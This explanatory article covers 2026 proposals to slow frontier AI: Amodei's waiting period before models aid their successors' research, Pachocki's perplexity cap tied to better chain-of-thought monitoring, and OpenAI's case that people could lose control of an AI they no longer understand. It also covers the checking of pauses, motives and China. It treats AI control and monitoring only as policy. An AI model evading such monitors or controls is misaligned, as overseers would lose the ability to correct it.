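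He proposed that labs give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies and governments in democratic countries agree on limits, and that the United States then seek an agreement with China. He did not want training to stop. According to thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the policy writer Dean Ball, who had signed an earlier letter in favour of pacing, expected only a temporary slowdown, to a rate "still much faster than even today's".

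The second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), followed on 30 November and outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and general limits on pace. Government agencies or testers they license would examine the models. The law could block the training or use of a model that reached a dangerous level of ability without matching safeguards.

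Under the proposed speed limit, a lab that trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, with an exemption for safety research.

Invented numbers can illustrate the effect of such a wait. Suppose a new model could complete the research for its successor in 20 days, while the older model would need 40. Under a 14-day wait, the older model does the first 35% of the work and the new one finishes the rest in 13 days, so the research takes 27 days instead of 20. Under a 60-day wait, the older model completes the research alone in 40 days. If the new model needed 200 days and the older one 400, the 14-day wait would add only 7 days to the 200, and the 60-day wait would add 30. The rule therefore slows AI research proportionally more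 when the research is faster. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a reactor.

The wait would also weaken one reason to cut safety tests. A lab that finishes them in two days gains no research advantage over a lab that takes fifty if neither may use its model for research until day 60. But the rule would not stop a company from rushing the same model to customers. It also depends on how a company separates safety research from other research, an objection raised in Tech Trenches. A tool that finds errors in training code, for instance, helps with both.

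The mathematician Olle Häggström compared Amodei's first essay to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After the second essay, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) that 85 would have been more accurate than 50. He assumed, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement took off. Six 14-day waits would add at most 84 days, while six 90-day waits could add about a year and a half. His objection is therefore strong against Anthropic's experiment but weaker against the proposed law.

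### A limit tied to perplexity

In September, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI urged extreme caution and, in *An Alien Mind* (2026), called for voluntary slowdowns. On 22 November, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he proposed a way to measure how far labs had gone.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. *Perplexity* measures how well it predicts the tokens that actually come next in a text kept out of its training. If the model gave those tokens the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

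log-perplexity = −(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *n*.

Lower scores are better, and a model that predicted every token correctly and with certainty would score 0. The third column below converts OpenAI's scores into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Abilities, according to Pachocki |
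|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A more recent model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown, but probably transformative |

Pachocki wants labs to agree on a score that none will exceed until they can understand and monitor their models better. The condition for going further might be a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought. He considers this urgent because OpenAI's models suddenly began solving one open mathematical problem after another, and he thinks the same could happen in pretraining research as early as 2027. If that happened, safety research would probably not keep up.

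Once a lab reached the agreed limit, it could advance only by meeting the safety milestone, much as a submarine could not get its full certificate without its safety records. A manager who wanted the next model sooner would have a reason to add people to safety work. Labs below the limit would keep racing as before.

A lab at the limit could also keep improving its models in other ways. Pachocki concedes that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. A limit on perplexity alone would therefore shift effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning, the stage that OpenAI had paused in August. He proposes combining perplexity with other measures, which would reduce this problem if the labs chose them well.

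The measurements would have to be very precise, since all the progress from GPT-3.5 to the mathematical results took place within 0.23 points. OpenAI measures its scores on its own internal code, and other labs use other texts. Microsoft's AI chief objected that scores from different labs are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Pachocki accepts this but expects labs can find a way to compare their models. An independent body could help by keeping a common test text secret, so that nobody could train on it.

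Google DeepMind researchers objected that a low perplexity score does not prove accuracy. This is true, but Pachocki treats perplexity as a sign that new abilities are coming, not as a test of any particular one. A more serious problem is that part of any text is unpredictable, so the score has a floor above 0, and nobody knows where it is. Near that floor, a small improvement in the score could mean a large increase in ability.

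Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed the proposal and called it "the most important thing OpenAI has published in awhile", according to bdnews24's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). Pachocki did not suggest a first limit or a date for one. The range from 0.68 to 0.70 is his guess about where new abilities will appear.

### Agreement or law

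Hours after Amodei's second essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. They argue that people could lose control of even an AI that shared human values if they no longer understood it. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that they want the limit to rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, and want labs to be required to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold.

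The second principle would put the burden of proof on the lab that wants to continue. OpenAI says it has voluntarily begun doing something similar. According to Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*, it now writes a *safety case*, an argument that the training will be safe enough, before a large round of reinforcement learning. Altman thought OpenAI's older safety framework focused too much on finished models. A safety case that the company both writes and approves is still a weak safeguard, because managers under pressure can accept a poor one.

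The main disagreement is over who should decide. OpenAI wants the labs to agree on standards, while Amodei wants a law because he does not trust large technology companies to regulate themselves. Diario TI points out that OpenAI's statement neither names anyone to verify the limits nor sets a penalty for breaking them. Altman had argued in September that companies need not wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law. An agreement could therefore come sooner than a law, but it would be easier to break. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, the second team gains by breaking it. OpenAI wrote that a lab that slows down alone cannot tell whether the others are doing the same.

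### Can anyone check a pause?

Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know the six-week delay happened. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date, and Anthropic will decide when its safeguards are good enough to begin. The same is true of most of the other pauses. A company could in theory announce a delay it needed anyway, perhaps because its computers were not ready.

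Anthropic stated in its share prospectus, filed on 26 October, that it had recently delayed pretraining for more than a month to protect the new model from theft. This is some independent reason to believe the company, because a false statement in a prospectus could expose it to legal penalties. For that reason, even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did reschedule something.

Embedded evaluators could check much more, such as whether training had started and which tests a team had dropped. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. They might also make it safer for rivals to slow down, since firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model pace themselves more easily when they can see each other's progress. OpenAI and Anthropic now both let some evaluators in, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that neither has given them an employee's full access, partly because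 the companies want to protect their trade secrets.

### Sacrifice or self-interest

Supporters believe the companies are giving up part of a valuable lead. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind welcomed Amodei's first essay. Amodei believes one company's example can change the others. He asks new recruits to tell the employers they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says rivals often take more interest in a practice after a few people mention it. Altman has postponed OpenAI's stock market listing until 2027, saying concerns about the safety of advanced AI made a listing now inadvisable.

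Anthropic did not wait, and listed its shares on 19 November, raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering ever. Tech Trenches notes that the prospectus described the delay as a risk to investors, while eleven days after the listing the same delay was presented as proof of leadership on safety. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the second essay. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise does not show that investors liked the delay, but they clearly did not regard six weeks as a serious loss. A listed company also has to worry about meeting analysts' forecasts, and Caskey and Ozel found more injuries at firms that only just met them.

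Some critics doubted Anthropic's motives well before the listing. After the company made a conditional call in June for a pause, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think the call was genuine and that Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead." Anthropic later delayed a model without waiting for its rivals, which partly contradicts him.

Another charge is *regulatory capture*, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of this in October 2025. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, made a similar argument after the second essay, according to Freedom Bunker. He said that large labs with many lawyers would write the rules and keep newcomers out. He also said that Amodei had not explained who would control the officials with the power to stop an AI.

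The worry about officials is reasonable, since the Soviet nuclear regulator belonged to the ministry it was supposed to supervise. The charge of regulatory capture fits Amodei's proposals less well. He opposes a federal law that would stop states from setting stricter rules, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they obey the law. A company that wanted a friendly regulator to protect it would probably ask for the opposite. But Anthropic could still afford expensive tests more easily than a small firm trying to catch up.

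Mowshowitz supports most of the proposals but expects them to achieve little without strong enforcement. Large labs already test their models, so a law that only requires tests would change little. He also thinks a company could easily produce a risk report that satisfies the rules and reveals almost nothing. His deeper objection is to Anthropic's strategy of leading the field in order to improve it. Amodei admits that a leading company speeds up everyone else, and that one slightly behind can still set an example. Mowshowitz concludes that the benefits of leading don't justify the extra speed. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant developer joined it.

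### The argument about China

President Trump refused to slow down. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The fear is that if American companies slow down, Chinese ones will overtake them. Amodei partly shares this fear and gives it as one reason for rejecting a complete pause.

The strength of the argument depends on the size of the American lead. Amodei says American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so a six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead. Two 90-day waits could use up a six-month lead if each delayed a lab by its full length and Chinese labs kept their pace. In practice, older models would continue working during each wait, so the loss would be smaller. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, and doubts that a Chinese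 lab that caught up would then push far ahead.

Amodei would protect the lead by continuing to restrict exports of advanced chips to China. This makes it easier for American companies to slow down, but it also makes the proposal look hostile to China, which has little reason to join a slowdown meant to keep it behind. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called his first essay an attempt to restrain China's AI development and preserve American dominance.

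The American government has allowed some forms of coordination. In late September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary agreement on AI safety. According to Mowshowitz, it gave the labs permission to meet and agree on safety standards, which they might otherwise have avoided for fear of breaking competition law. The United States and China also agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.
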